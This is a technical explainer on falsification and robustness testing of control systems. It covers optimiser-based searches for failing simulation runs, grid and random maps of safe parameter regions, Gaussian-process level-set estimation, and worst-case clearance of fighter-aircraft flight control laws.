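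### Searching for a failing run

For most systems nobody can compute Γ(δ) exactly, so engineers use falsification, an automated search for a run with a negative score. The search keeps δ fixed and varies the starting state and the loop's external inputs. In the competition's F-16 benchmark, it varies the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. In the five-car benchmark, it varies the first car's throttle and brake, which can change throughout the run.

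A search program can't choose a separate input value for every instant of a simulation, because there are infinitely many instants. The usual solution, described by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, is to choose values only at certain times, called control points, and interpolate between them. In one version of the five-car benchmark, throttle and brake each stay constant for 5 seconds at a time, so a 100-second drive becomes a list of 40 numbers. The program simulates the drive, computes its score and uses the result to choose the next list. It stops when a score falls below zero or when it reaches its simulation limit.

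Deshmukh and colleagues warn that using too many control points makes the search inefficient, while using too few may leave the program unable to produce the input that causes the failure.

Zhang and colleagues choose new candidates with CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It needs only the scores, so the controller and the simulator can both be black boxes. Nikolaus Hansen's tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) gives the formula that produces each round of candidates:

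x_k ~ m + σ·N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ.

Here each candidate x_k is one list of starting values and inputs. In each round, the algorithm draws λ candidates at random around the centre m. The step size σ sets how widely they spread, and the covariance matrix C sets the directions in which they spread most. After each round, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates, those with the lowest scores, and then adjusts σ and C.

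For the cart at a gain of 1.775, the only unknown is the starting position. Suppose the first cloud is centred at 1.0 and contains the starts 0.88, 0.95, 1.02 and 1.13, with scores of about 0.089, 0.088, 0.072 and 0.025. The last two scores are the lowest, and weighting their starts by one third and two thirds moves the centre to about 1.09. The next cloud could then easily include a start near 1.2, which has a score of −0.004. The first two scores are almost equal because they reflect the settling margin rather than the wall margin. If the whole cloud had been below 0.98, the scores would have given little indication of which way to move the centre.

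The matrix C matters when there are several unknowns. *Evolution strategies applied to the problem of line profile decomposition*, which uses the algorithm to analyse quasar light, explains that each update makes steps like the recently successful ones more likely. If more throttle and less brake together keep lowering the score, the cloud stretches in that direction.

Breach and PSY-TaLiRo are toolboxes for the whole procedure. Breach runs in MATLAB. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes how its developers set it up for that year's competition. Breach first tried up to 64 inputs made only of extreme values, such as full throttle or none, then added evenly scattered samples to bring the total to 100. Starting from the most promising results, it then searched for lower scores with Nelder–Mead, a method that moves a small group of points step by step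 towards them.

PSY-TaLiRo is a Python toolbox. The user supplies a specification, a system, an optimiser and some options, and the toolbox returns every set of values tried, with its score (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The system can be any function that turns inputs into a recorded run, or real hardware. Zhang and colleagues' framework can call either toolbox to estimate Γ(δ), but their main experiments use CMA-ES with 100 simulations per setting.

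### When the search finds nothing

A search returns the lowest score it found, which can be higher than Γ(δ) but never lower, so any error makes the setting look safer than it is. If the lowest score found is negative, the setting is unsafe in the simulator. If it is positive, the setting may be safe, or the search may have missed a failing run.

This mistake can happen even with the cart. At a gain of 1.775, ten random starts have a 79% chance of all missing the small failing range, and a hundred have a 9% chance. Guided searches usually do better, but Deshmukh and colleagues describe two ways they get stuck. The search may settle in a local minimum, where every small change raises the score although a much lower score exists elsewhere. The score may also be flat over a wide area, leaving the search no direction to follow. This often happens when the outputs are yes-or-no values.

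The competition includes a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. In 2021, when the tools could choose the shape of the input, Breach found a violation in 48 of 50 trials, two other tools found one in all 50, and four found none. When the rules restricted the input to 20 constant segments of equal length, none of the seven tools with reported results found a violation. Perhaps no input of that shape violates the requirement, but the controller is unsafe for other inputs within the same limits.

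The condenser was still a benchmark in 2025. Khandait and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, report that a tool called FReaK found a violation of the requirement in all ten trials with free input shapes, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulated runs, calculates the most dangerous input for that model and tries it on the original. No other tool found a violation with free inputs. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year, so anyone who read only the 2026 table could easily think the controller was safe.

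Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten trials for each requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because each tool did well on some problems and poorly on others. On the requirement about the gap between the last two cars, random inputs never caused a violation. ForeSee, a tool designed for the scale problem, found one in eight of ten trials and needed 523 simulations on average in those eight. CRLFal, which trains a neural network to choose the inputs, also succeeded in eight trials, with an average of 44 simulations. Part-X found no violation and estimated that the share of failing inputs was zero. That share may well be tiny, but under the strict reading the controller fails the requirement if even one input violates it.

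GLLMPro, a newcomer, uses OpenAI's GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, to suggest inputs. For a requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, GLLMPro found a violation in its first simulation in all ten trials. With the same fixed input format, random inputs and two of the other tools never found one. The prompts kept the benchmark's original signal names, so GPT-5 may have recognised a public test problem, although full throttle with no brake is also an obvious guess. On another requirement, involving five cars, GLLMPro found a violation in only seven trials, while random inputs found one in all ten.

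A reported violation is much easier to check than a result with no violations, because anyone can rerun the same input. Ernst and colleagues introduced such checks in 2021 and found configuration errors and numerical differences between tools. One tool, FalCAuN, searches a simplified model learned from the simulator. On some gearbox requirements, the inputs it reported as violations scored about 18 on average in the original model, so many of them were not violations there.

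No comparable check exists for a search that finds no violation, except to search again with a larger budget, another tool or a different input shape. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a setting where 100 simulations found no failing run as "not falsified in the given budget".

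## Mapping safe and unsafe regions with grids and random samples

A sweep repeats the search for a failing run at many parameter settings and marks each setting as safe or unsafe. The engineer can lay out the settings on a grid or draw them at random. The result is a map in which the boundary of the safe region lies somewhere between the settings marked safe and those marked unsafe.

### A grid for the cart

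The cart that always starts at position 1 needs only one run per setting, so its map fits in a small table. Let the actuator gain g and the sensor factor s each take the values 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Each step multiplies the position by 1 − 0.8gs, which gives these scores:

| | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 | g = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6 | −0.083 | 0.062 | 0.096 |
| s = 1.0 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| s = 1.4 | 0.096 | 0.100 | −0.068 |

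Two opposite corners are unsafe. The cart misses its deadline when both factors are low and hits the wall when both are high. Changing one factor at a time would miss both corners.

The grid locates the boundary only to within one cell. In the bottom row, the cart passes at a gain of 1.0 and fails at 1.4. A straight line between the scores at those two gains crosses zero at about 1.24, but the cart stays safe up to about 1.34. The score stays near 0.1 for more than half of the interval and then drops, so two points are too few to locate the crossing accurately.

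### What a sweep costs

A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells. If the search for a failing run uses 100 simulations per cell, the map takes 40,000 simulations, or about 11 hours at one second each. With ten values per parameter, a grid over k parameters has 10^k cells, so six parameters need a million cells and 100 million simulations, which would take more than three years at the same speed. The cells don't depend on each other and can run in parallel, but each added parameter still multiplies the work by ten. This growth is one reason aircraft engineers have compared optimisers with grids.

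Random sampling has no such fixed price. The engineer draws as many settings as the budget allows and can stop at any point.

### What a sweep misses

If an unsafe region covers 1% of the parameter range, the probability that 100 random samples all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Getting that below 5% takes about 300 samples. This calculation depends on the unsafe share of the range and not directly on the number of parameters, but that share tends to shrink as parameters are added, so random sampling, like a grid, tends to need more points. An unsafe region that spans 30% of each axis covers 9% of a two-parameter range and only 0.07% of a six-parameter range.

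Grids have gaps of a known size. On a unit square with grid points 0.05 apart, the middle of each cell is about 0.035 from the four nearest points. A disc of almost that radius, covering 0.39% of the square, can fit between them. Any larger disc inside the square contains at least one grid point, whereas 400 random samples would miss a disc covering 0.39% of the square about 21% of the time.

Long, thin unsafe regions are easier for a grid to miss. An unsafe strip just under 0.05 wide can lie between two neighbouring grid lines and run the whole length of the square. The grid would miss this strip even though it covers nearly 5% of the area, while 400 random samples would almost certainly hit it. A mechanical resonance that appears only in a narrow band of stiffness could plausibly produce such a strip.

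A map can also wrongly label a tested setting as safe, because the search there may miss a failing run. With a fixed number of simulations, testing more settings leaves fewer runs for each. For example, 40,000 simulations can cover 400 settings with 100 runs each or 4,000 settings with 10 runs each. The second option gives a finer map, but each "safe" label is less reliable.

### Maps of classical and learned controllers

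For their 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues assembled eight simulated systems whose parameters a user can change.

| System | What must hold | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | pole angle and cart position stay within limits | cart mass, pole mass, pole length, pushing force |
| Lunar Lander | craft stays roughly upright and nears its target as it descends | wind, turbulence, gravity |
| Car-Circle | car stays between two walls while circling | force, speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
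| CarRun | car stays between two walls on a track | speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
| Adaptive cruise control | car keeps a safe distance from the car in front | car's mass, front car's minimum and maximum acceleration |
| Fuel control | air-to-fuel ratio stays near its reference | errors of two sensors |
| Lane keeping | car stays near the lane's centre line | curvature and position of two turns |
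| Water tank | water level stays near its target | inflow rate, outflow rate |

Six of the systems have both a classical controller and a learned one, while the two car-and-wall systems have only a learned controller. Lane keeping required too much computation to run, which left five pairs of classical and learned controllers. For each controller, the researchers chose two parameters and sampled 100 settings at random, then did the same with CMA-ES choosing the settings. They ran each method three times. Each count in the table is the total number of violations across the three runs, out of 300 settings.

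| System | Classical, random | Learned, random | Classical, CMA-ES | Learned, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 27 | 66 | 17 | 69 |
| Lunar Lander | 73 | 99 | 35 | 74 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 55 | 5 | 43 |
| Fuel control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tank | 108 | 90 | 61 | 45 |
| Car-Circle | – | 98 | – | 22 |
| CarRun | – | 88 | – | 76 |

The random counts estimate how much of each range is unsafe, because random sampling doesn't favour any part of it, but the CMA-ES counts are not such an estimate. CMA-ES searched for violations close to the nominal parameters and concentrated its samples around the boundary.

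The classical and learned controllers differ most on adaptive cruise control. The classical controller uses model predictive control, which simulates a model of the car a short time ahead and picks the commands with the best predicted outcome. Based on the random samples, about 0.3% of the range is unsafe for this controller and about 18% for the learned one. Two of the three random runs on the classical controller found no violation, which is unsurprising because 100 samples would miss a region this small about 72% of the time. CMA-ES, guided by the scores, found at least one violation in every run.

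In the water tank, by contrast, the classical controller had more violations than the learned one. Neither controller produced a violation in the fuel system, which Zhang and colleagues describe as always robust in the range they tested. That range came from Toyota, which published the fuel system as a test problem. Larger sensor errors might make either controller fail, so the lack of violations doesn't show which is more robust.

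The number of violations depends as much on which parameters are varied as on which controller is tested. When the researchers varied all three Lunar Lander parameters, random sampling found 134 violations in 300 samples for the classical controller and 210 for the learned one, up from 73 and 99.

A 20 by 20 heat map for each controller, computed with a separate search in every cell, shows the shape of the regions. In Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and adaptive cruise control, the classical controllers had larger safe regions and higher peak scores. Their scores often declined smoothly towards the boundary, while those of the learned controllers tended to change abruptly. The learned cruise controller's score fell suddenly where the parameter for the front car's maximum acceleration was about 0.17, and the learned water-tank controller's score went from positive to negative near an inflow rate of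 0.1. The learned Cart-Pole controller's scores fluctuated from cell to cell.

An engineer reading the map can estimate where the boundary lies if the score falls gradually toward it, but gets no warning if the score drops abruptly between two grid points. The classical Cart-Pole controller was an exception to the pattern in the same data. Its score was flat across the safe region and then dropped sharply at one part of the boundary. CMA-ES therefore had little to guide its search, and it did no better than random sampling there at finding small violating deviations.

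Zhang and colleagues present the comparison between the two kinds of controller as an observation that needs further work, and say it was not their main aim. Their caution seems right, because each system has one learned controller and at most one classical controller, and a different training run might give a different map. They also acknowledge that the search inside each cell may not reliably find the lowest score, which could explain some of the fluctuation between cells. The cruise-control gap is too wide to be sampling noise, but it comes from only two controllers and may not hold for others.

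### Spending simulations near the boundary

Most cells in a heat map lie deep inside the safe or the unsafe region, where another simulation adds little information. Level-set estimation is meant to find the boundary without simulating those cells. The level set consists of the settings where the score equals a threshold, here zero.

The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untested settings from the scores at tested ones. It assumes that nearby settings tend to have similar scores. For each setting, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

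Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turn these predictions into a procedure. It puts an interval around each predicted score. A setting whose whole interval lies above the threshold counts as above it, one whose whole interval lies below counts as below, and the rest stay unclassified. The next measurement goes to the most ambiguous of the unclassified settings. With a threshold of zero and 95% intervals, the ambiguity is

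1.96 × (standard deviation) − |predicted score|.

This is the same as the "straddle" rule that Bryan and colleagues had proposed in 2005 without a theoretical justification. Take three settings:

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Interval | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.40 | none, safe |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.146 |
| C | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.039 |

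The next simulation goes to B. Setting C has a prediction closer to zero, but the model knows its score quite well already.

Gotovos and colleagues developed the method for problems such as mapping algae in a lake, where a boat uses time and battery power for every measurement. They prove that, with high probability, every classification is correct to within a chosen error ε. For a common smooth model with d parameters, the number of measurements T must satisfy T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε², where C is a constant. Halving the error therefore takes somewhat more than four times as many measurements. The proof assumes that the true function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, and they call the task "a hopeless endeavor" without one. If a controller's score drops abruptly between the safe and unsafe regions, the smoothness assumption is wrong at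 the boundary.

In later work, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose each sample to enlarge the region classified, using the model, as above the threshold with high probability. This suits an engineer who mainly wants a large region to operate in. Many methods rate every unclassified point on a dense grid before choosing the next sample. They don't simulate those points, but rating them takes a lot of computation as the grid grows. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) removes the need for a grid.

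### Gaussian processes applied to controllers

Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, applied this approach to the scores of control systems. Their model gives each setting a probability p that the run meets its specification. The next simulations go mostly to settings with high entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

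which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. They run five or ten simulations at a time and add a step that spreads each batch out, because otherwise the whole batch could land in one small uncertain patch.

One test used an adaptive controller, which estimates two unknown plant parameters as it runs. Its tracking error had to stay within 1 unit for 40 seconds. The procedure simulated 350 of the 40,401 settings in the candidate grid, starting with 50 random ones. On average, it misclassified about 24% fewer settings than the best competing rule, which samples wherever the standard deviation is largest.

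Another test used a simulated autopilot for a small aircraft, the de Havilland Beaver. While turning to a new heading, the autopilot had to keep the altitude within 35 feet of its starting value for 50 seconds. The parameters were the initial roll, pitch and heading and one moment of inertia, on a grid of 937,692 settings. After 500 simulations, far fewer than testing every setting would require, the model's average error was below 3%, though 3% of the grid would be about 28,000 settings. Errors were much rarer among predictions that the model made with at least 95% confidence, so an engineer could use the confidence levels to see roughly where the map is less reliable.

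These savings depend on two conditions. First, the simulations were deterministic and the starting state was fixed apart from the varied angles, so each setting needed only one run. Second, Quindlen and colleagues re-estimated the model's hyperparameters, which control how quickly the score can vary in each direction, after each batch. When they kept the initial values, extra simulations could make the predictions worse.

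The earlier paper *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) maps the safe region from pass-or-fail results alone. This suits tests that give no score, but it loses information about how close each run came to failing. *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) later extended the Gaussian-process method to cases where turbulence or sensor noise makes runs at the same setting differ. It maps the probability of meeting the specification rather than the worst-case score. It estimates that probability from single noisy runs at different settings, assuming that the scores at each setting follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. In the adaptive-control test, discarding the 5% of predictions with the least confidence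 lowered the average error by 12 to 22%.

### Safe, unsafe and undecided boxes

A single Gaussian process handles cliffs badly because it assumes the same smoothness across the whole range. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, fit many small ones instead. Their algorithm starts with one box covering the whole range and repeats these steps:

1. It samples settings in each undecided box, adding some where the local model expects the lowest scores.
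2. It estimates a cautious lower limit and a cautious upper limit for the scores in the box.
3. If the lower limit is above zero, it labels the box as satisfying the specification. If the upper limit is below zero, it labels the box as violating.
4. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along a randomly chosen axis, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

The algorithm keeps testing labelled boxes and withdraws a label when new samples contradict it, whereas Gotovos and colleagues' procedure never revises a classification.

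On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, the samples gathered along the border, as intended. On one function, plain random sampling with 150,000 evaluations estimated the violating area at 0.302, and Part-X's local models estimated it at 0.304. However, the violating and undecided boxes together covered 1.176, almost four times as much. Treating every undecided box as unsafe is therefore cautious but may discard a lot of safe range.

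Pedrielli and colleagues also ran the competition's F-16 benchmark, in which an automatic system must keep the aircraft above zero altitude for 15 seconds. They repeated the test at eight starting altitudes, in effect sweeping one parameter, and searched over the initial angles at each altitude. Both methods had 50 runs per altitude, with 5,000 simulations per run.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a violation | Random runs with a violation | Lowest score found by Part-X |
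|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300.0 | 50 | 50 | −38.46 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,338.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2,350.0 | 0 | 0 | 11.62 |
| 2,400.0 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no violations, although violations exist. Part-X estimated that they fill about 3 millionths of the box. If that estimate is right, random sampling had roughly a 43% chance of missing them all. But Part-X also missed them in 46 of its 50 runs, so an engineer who ran it only once would probably have wrongly concluded that there were none.

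The lowest score, shown in the last column, rises by almost exactly one foot for each foot of starting altitude. A straight line through the results at 2,300 and 2,350 feet crosses zero at 2,338.4 feet, very close to the boundary found with fine steps. With a smooth score, two well-searched settings did nearly as well as a fine sweep. It would be risky to expect the same of the learned cruise controller.

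Part-X estimates the share of the tested region that violates the requirement even when it finds no violation. At 2,338.5 feet the estimate was again about 3 millionths, with a confidence interval that included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such results inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the risk or keep sampling. They also derive bounds on the volume of wrongly labelled boxes, but these assume that the hyperparameters are known. Badly set hyperparameters caused trouble for Quindlen and colleagues.

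### The neighbourhood of a known violation

Once a sweep has found a violation, the engineer needs to know whether it is an isolated point or part of a larger unsafe region. Changing each parameter separately until the violation disappears can overestimate the size of that region. For the cart, which violates safety at g = 1.4 and s = 1.4, either factor can drop to 1.34 before the cart becomes safe if the other stays at 1.4. An unsafe box that starts at 1.34 on both axes would be too large, because the cart is safe at g = 1.34 and s = 1.34. The box has to start at about 1.37 on both axes to contain only violations.

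Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017), in *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for such boxes by simulating samples around the violation. They use a constraint solver to find a box that contains the violation and excludes every sample that passed. They then simulate 1,300 new random points from the box and accept it only if all of them fail. If any point passes, they shrink the box and test it again with new points, because reusing points that were used to draw the box would bias the test. They put the chance of accepting a box in which fewer than 99% of points violate the specification at about 1 in 4,000.

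The paper's first example is an automatic transmission, with a violation that consists of seven successive throttle values. Changing one value at a time suggested that only the fifth mattered. The box, which allows all seven to vary together, showed that the second, third, fifth and sixth all had to stay close to their original values.

They also examined a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. The search had found a run with severely high blood sugar by choosing 111 values, 103 of them sensor errors. Only four of those values mattered: the time and size of the first meal, the time of the second, and the ratio used to calculate insulin doses from carbohydrates. None was a sensor error, so an engineer could stop looking for the cause in the sensor. The method requires a lot of computation, since each pancreas violation took 10,000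 simulations before the testing of boxes began.

Another violation, in which the controller delivered insulin while blood sugar was low, had a very narrow box around it. It occurred at the end of the 720-minute simulation, and small changes to the inputs eliminated it. Diwakaran and colleagues note that engineers may treat such a fragile violation as unlikely, or even as an artefact of the model.

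## Searching for the worst case within fixed limits

An engineer who only wants to know how badly the controller can do within given limits doesn't need a map of the safe region. Each parameter gets a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box of settings, and an optimiser looks for the lowest score inside it:

lowest score = min { Γ(δ) : δ is in the box }.

Because Γ(δ) is already a minimum over runs, the optimiser can vary the parameters and the runs together. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite do this for a fighter aircraft, searching for the most dangerous stick movements and the worst parameter values at the same time. Other studies fix the manoeuvre, so each setting needs only one simulation.

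### Clearing an aircraft to fly

Aerospace engineers use worst-case search in the clearance of flight control laws (aircraft controllers), a demonstration required before an aircraft may fly. Designers often make fighters naturally unstable to improve performance, and these aircraft can fly only because the controller keeps correcting them.

*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) explains that, before flight tests, the manufacturer must prove to the authorities that the controller works throughout the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) in which the aircraft may fly. The proof has to allow for different loads under the wings, which change the aircraft's mass and balance, for aerodynamic data that engineers know only within bounds, and for errors in the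 sensors that measure speed and angle of attack. It must also show that the aircraft is stable with a margin in gain and phase. The required size of that margin comes from practical experience rather than theory.

According to *Hybrid Optimisation Schemes for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, 2005), engineers in the European industry usually set each uncertain parameter to its minimum or maximum and test every combination at each point in a grid of flight conditions. Testing k parameters this way takes 2^k simulations per flight condition, so five parameters need 32 and fifteen need 32,768.

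Testing only the extremes works for the cart with gain g and sensor factor s. Its score depends only on the product gs and falls steadily as the product moves away from 1.25 in either direction, so the lowest score in any box is at a corner. An analyst cannot assume this of an aircraft, where an intermediate value of one parameter may be the most dangerous. Menon and colleagues add that the worst flight condition may lie between the ones chosen for testing.

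Intermediate values mattered on a research version of the Harrier jump jet. In *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Bates, Mannchen and colleagues compared the extreme-value test with a method based on the structured singular value, which measures how much model error a loop can tolerate. They used five uncertain parameters and seven flight conditions. In three of the seven, the combination with the smallest stability margin was not at the extremes, and the extreme-value test made the aircraft look safer than it was. At one of these conditions, the worst case found by the test had the aircraft's inertia at its minimum and its centre of gravity at its maximum, but the actual worst case had them near the middle of their ranges, at 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. These were the second and third most influential of the five parameters. On another criterion, which limits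 how fast an unstable motion may grow, the two methods gave almost identical results.

The Harrier was one of three test aircraft in a project by GARTEUR, a European group for aeronautical research. From 1999 to 2002, its members compared five newer analysis methods with the extreme-value test. Lowenberg and Jones tracked how the aircraft's steady flight states change as a parameter varies, and also found a worse combination than the standard test had. Selier and colleagues report that the ten flight-control specialists from industry who then assessed the methods considered optimisation the most promising. It can handle any criterion engineers can compute from a simulation, whereas several of the other methods work only on linear models.

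### More parameters than a grid can handle

Varga, in *Optimisation-Based Clearance* (2002), ran the extreme-value test and an optimiser on the same problem. The aircraft was HIRM+, a simulated fighter based on a British research model, at eight combinations of speed and altitude and up to 51 angles of attack in each. Varga had a short list of the most relevant parameters (five for pitching, six for rolling and turning) and full lists of nine and fifteen. (The chapter gives the longer one as fourteen in one place.)

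For stability margins, the score comes from the loop's frequency response, which gives the gain and phase shift that the loop applies to a vibration of each frequency. At a gain of 0 decibels and a phase of −180 degrees, a vibration returns at full strength in step with itself, and the loop is on the verge of instability. The frequency response has to stay out of a region around this point. The official region is a polygon, but its corners would put kinks in the score, so Varga replaced it with an ellipse for the search:

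score = min over frequency of (gain/4.5)² + ((phase + 180)/35)² − 1.

The score is negative if the response enters the ellipse. After the search, Varga checked the worst cases against the original polygon, so the approximation did not determine which flight conditions passed.

The computing times, on a desktop computer of the period, show where the optimiser starts to pay off:

| Control loop | Short list | Grid, short list | Optimiser, short list | Optimiser, full list |
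|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail surfaces moving together (pitch) | 5 parameters | 3.6 hours | 5.5 hours | 11.9 hours |
| Tail surfaces moving oppositely (roll) | 6 parameters | 7.0 hours | 6.4 hours | 15.3 hours |
| Rudder | 6 parameters | 7.5 hours | 6.2 hours | 14.1 hours |

The grid was faster with five parameters, and the optimiser was slightly faster with six. Using the full parameter lists roughly doubled the optimiser's time. The grid would have taken 16 times as long with nine parameters and about 500 times as long with fifteen, or about five months for the roll loop.

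On the short lists, the grid and the optimiser rejected almost the same flight conditions. The optimiser found many worst cases away from the extremes, but these seldom changed whether a condition passed. The full lists revealed many more failures. At one combination of speed and altitude, both methods had cleared the roll loop on the short list at every angle of attack from −9 to 29 degrees, but the full list revealed a failure at 25 degrees. The difference was larger for a criterion that predicts whether the pilot and aircraft will start to oscillate against each other in roll. At another combination, all 15 angles from −2 to 12 degrees met the best of three handling levels with the short list, but only three did with the full list. The additional conditions that failed this criterion still reached the middle level, which can be acceptable.

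These extra failures come from the extra parameters, so they show what a grid limited to six parameters misses. They don't show that the optimiser is better than a grid at the same problem.

In a few cases the optimiser cleared a flight condition that the grid had rejected. Varga attributes this to parameter combinations at which the aircraft could not fly steadily or exceeded its load limits, either of which counts as an automatic rejection. The methods found such combinations only by chance. The optimiser's search was directed at small stability margins, not at settings that were unacceptable for other reasons.

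### A worst case between the grid points

Forssell and Hydén, in *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms* (2003), let the optimiser choose the flight condition as well. They tested ADMIRE, a simulated single-engine fighter developed in Sweden, whose controller was meant to keep the angle of attack and the load on the airframe within limits. Each run simulated 15 seconds of a combined pitch and roll manoeuvre, based on a test that Saab developed for its Gripen fighter. The optimiser looked for the highest peak angle of attack, because the aircraft may depart from controlled flight when the angle is too high.

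The grid covered six altitudes from 500 to 5,000 metres and five speeds from Mach 0.4 to 0.8. The optimisers could test any values within these ranges. Speed and altitude count as two of the parameters in the table.

| Method | Parameters | Runs | Peak angle of attack | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | 30 | 22.5° | 0.400 | 3,000 m |
| Annealing | 2 | 317 | 22.9° | 0.428 | 2,545 m |
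| Grid | 7 | 2,160 | 30.1° | 0.400 | 3,000 m |
| Annealing | 7 | 392 | 33.15° | 0.446 | 2,170 m |
| Genetic | 7 | 737 | 33.31° | 0.444 | 2,231 m |
| Annealing | 16 | 716 | 38.0° | 0.400 | 2,143 m |

With seven parameters, annealing found a peak 3 degrees higher than the grid did, in less than a fifth of the runs. The genetic algorithm's worst case had mass, centre of gravity and the three aerodynamic parameters at exactly the same extremes as the grid's. The whole difference came from the flight condition, which lay between Mach 0.4 and 0.5 and between 2,000 and 3,000 metres. A finer grid of speeds and altitudes would probably have found it too, but with more runs.

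The grid also placed the worst load on the airframe in the wrong part of the flight envelope. It found a worst case of 9.50 times the force of gravity at Mach 0.7, while annealing found 9.84 at Mach 0.47. An engineer who then tested more closely near Mach 0.7 would have missed the higher load.

Going from seven to sixteen parameters raised the peak further, to 38.0 degrees, and the load to 11.10 times gravity. Forssell and Hydén found that the error in the Mach sensor mattered most, and in the 38-degree case it was almost at its limit of −0.04. Aircraft controllers often adjust their gains to the measured speed, so a wrong reading can produce commands suited to a different flight condition. The shorter list had left out the sensor error, so no search over that list could have found the problem. Testing all combinations of extremes for the 14 uncertain parameters at the 30 grid conditions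 would have taken 491,520 runs, or nearly four months at the grid's rate of about 20 seconds per run. Forssell and Hydén did not attempt it.

### How the optimisers search

A gradient-based method changes each parameter slightly to see how the score changes, then moves in the direction that lowers it. Sequential quadratic programming, which Varga used for the main results, fits a simple curved approximation to the score around the current setting, finds the lowest point of that approximation within the limits, and repeats from there. It needs few runs when the score is smooth, but the local minimum it reaches from its starting point may not be the lowest score within the limits.

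The cart has two such valleys. Suppose the gain and the sensor factor can each range from 0.6 to 1.3, and the search starts with both at 1.2. Raising either one lowers the score very slightly, so the search moves to the corner where both are 1.3. The score there is 0.095, and the search stops because every permitted step would raise it. An engineer would wrongly conclude that the box is safe, because at the opposite corner, where both are 0.6, the score is −0.083 and the cart misses its deadline. A search from the nominal values would have gone to that corner.

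More recent theory has the same restriction. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a class of robustness problems in which the score has kinks and constraints tie the parameters together, sequential quadratic programming converges to points satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These conditions roughly mean that no small permitted step gives a first-order improvement, and the cart's harmless corner satisfies them too.

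Noise also makes gradient-based searches less reliable. For the criterion about pilot oscillations, Varga's program had to find the frequency at which the phase reaches −180 degrees. The computed phase sometimes jumped by 360 degrees, and small errors in locating the frequency made the score rough. With this rough score, sequential quadratic programming, which uses gradients, did somewhat worse than the grid. Pattern search, which compares scores at nearby points instead of using gradients, gave the best results for pitching but took about 2.6 times as long.

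Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing can escape a local worst case, a setting that is more dangerous than those nearby but not necessarily the most dangerous overall. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of settings. It picks parents at random, favouring those with worse results for the aircraft, combines their parameter values and occasionally changes a value at random. Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of a material, tries random steps and sometimes accepts one to a less dangerous setting, so it can move from one local worst case to another. As an artificial temperature falls, it accepts fewer such steps and settles. Like CMA-ES, both methods need only the result of each run.

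On ADMIRE with seven parameters, annealing used about half as many runs as the genetic algorithm and ended 0.16 degrees lower. Forssell and Hydén treat the two results as equivalent. The gap is small, but it means annealing stopped short of the worst case.

How often a method stops short becomes visible only when someone repeats the search. Menon and colleagues ran four methods 25 times each on ADMIRE, with five uncertain parameters and a fixed speed and altitude. The pilot pulls the stick back sharply and holds it for ten seconds, and the search looks for the highest angle of attack. One method was differential evolution, which makes new candidates from the differences between old ones:

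new setting = a + 0.8·(b − c),

where a, b and c are settings from the current population. On the cart, take a = (0.8, 0.9), b = (0.7, 0.8) and c = (0.9, 1.0), each giving the gain and the sensor factor. The new setting is (0.64, 0.74), with a score of 0.008, against 0.086 for a. The algorithm mixes the new values with those of an existing candidate and keeps the result if it is worse for the aircraft. The steps are long while the population is scattered and become shorter as it gathers around one place.

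| Method | Searches that reached the worst case | Simulations per search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 8 of 25 | 5,000 |
| Differential evolution | 25 of 25 | 3,600 |
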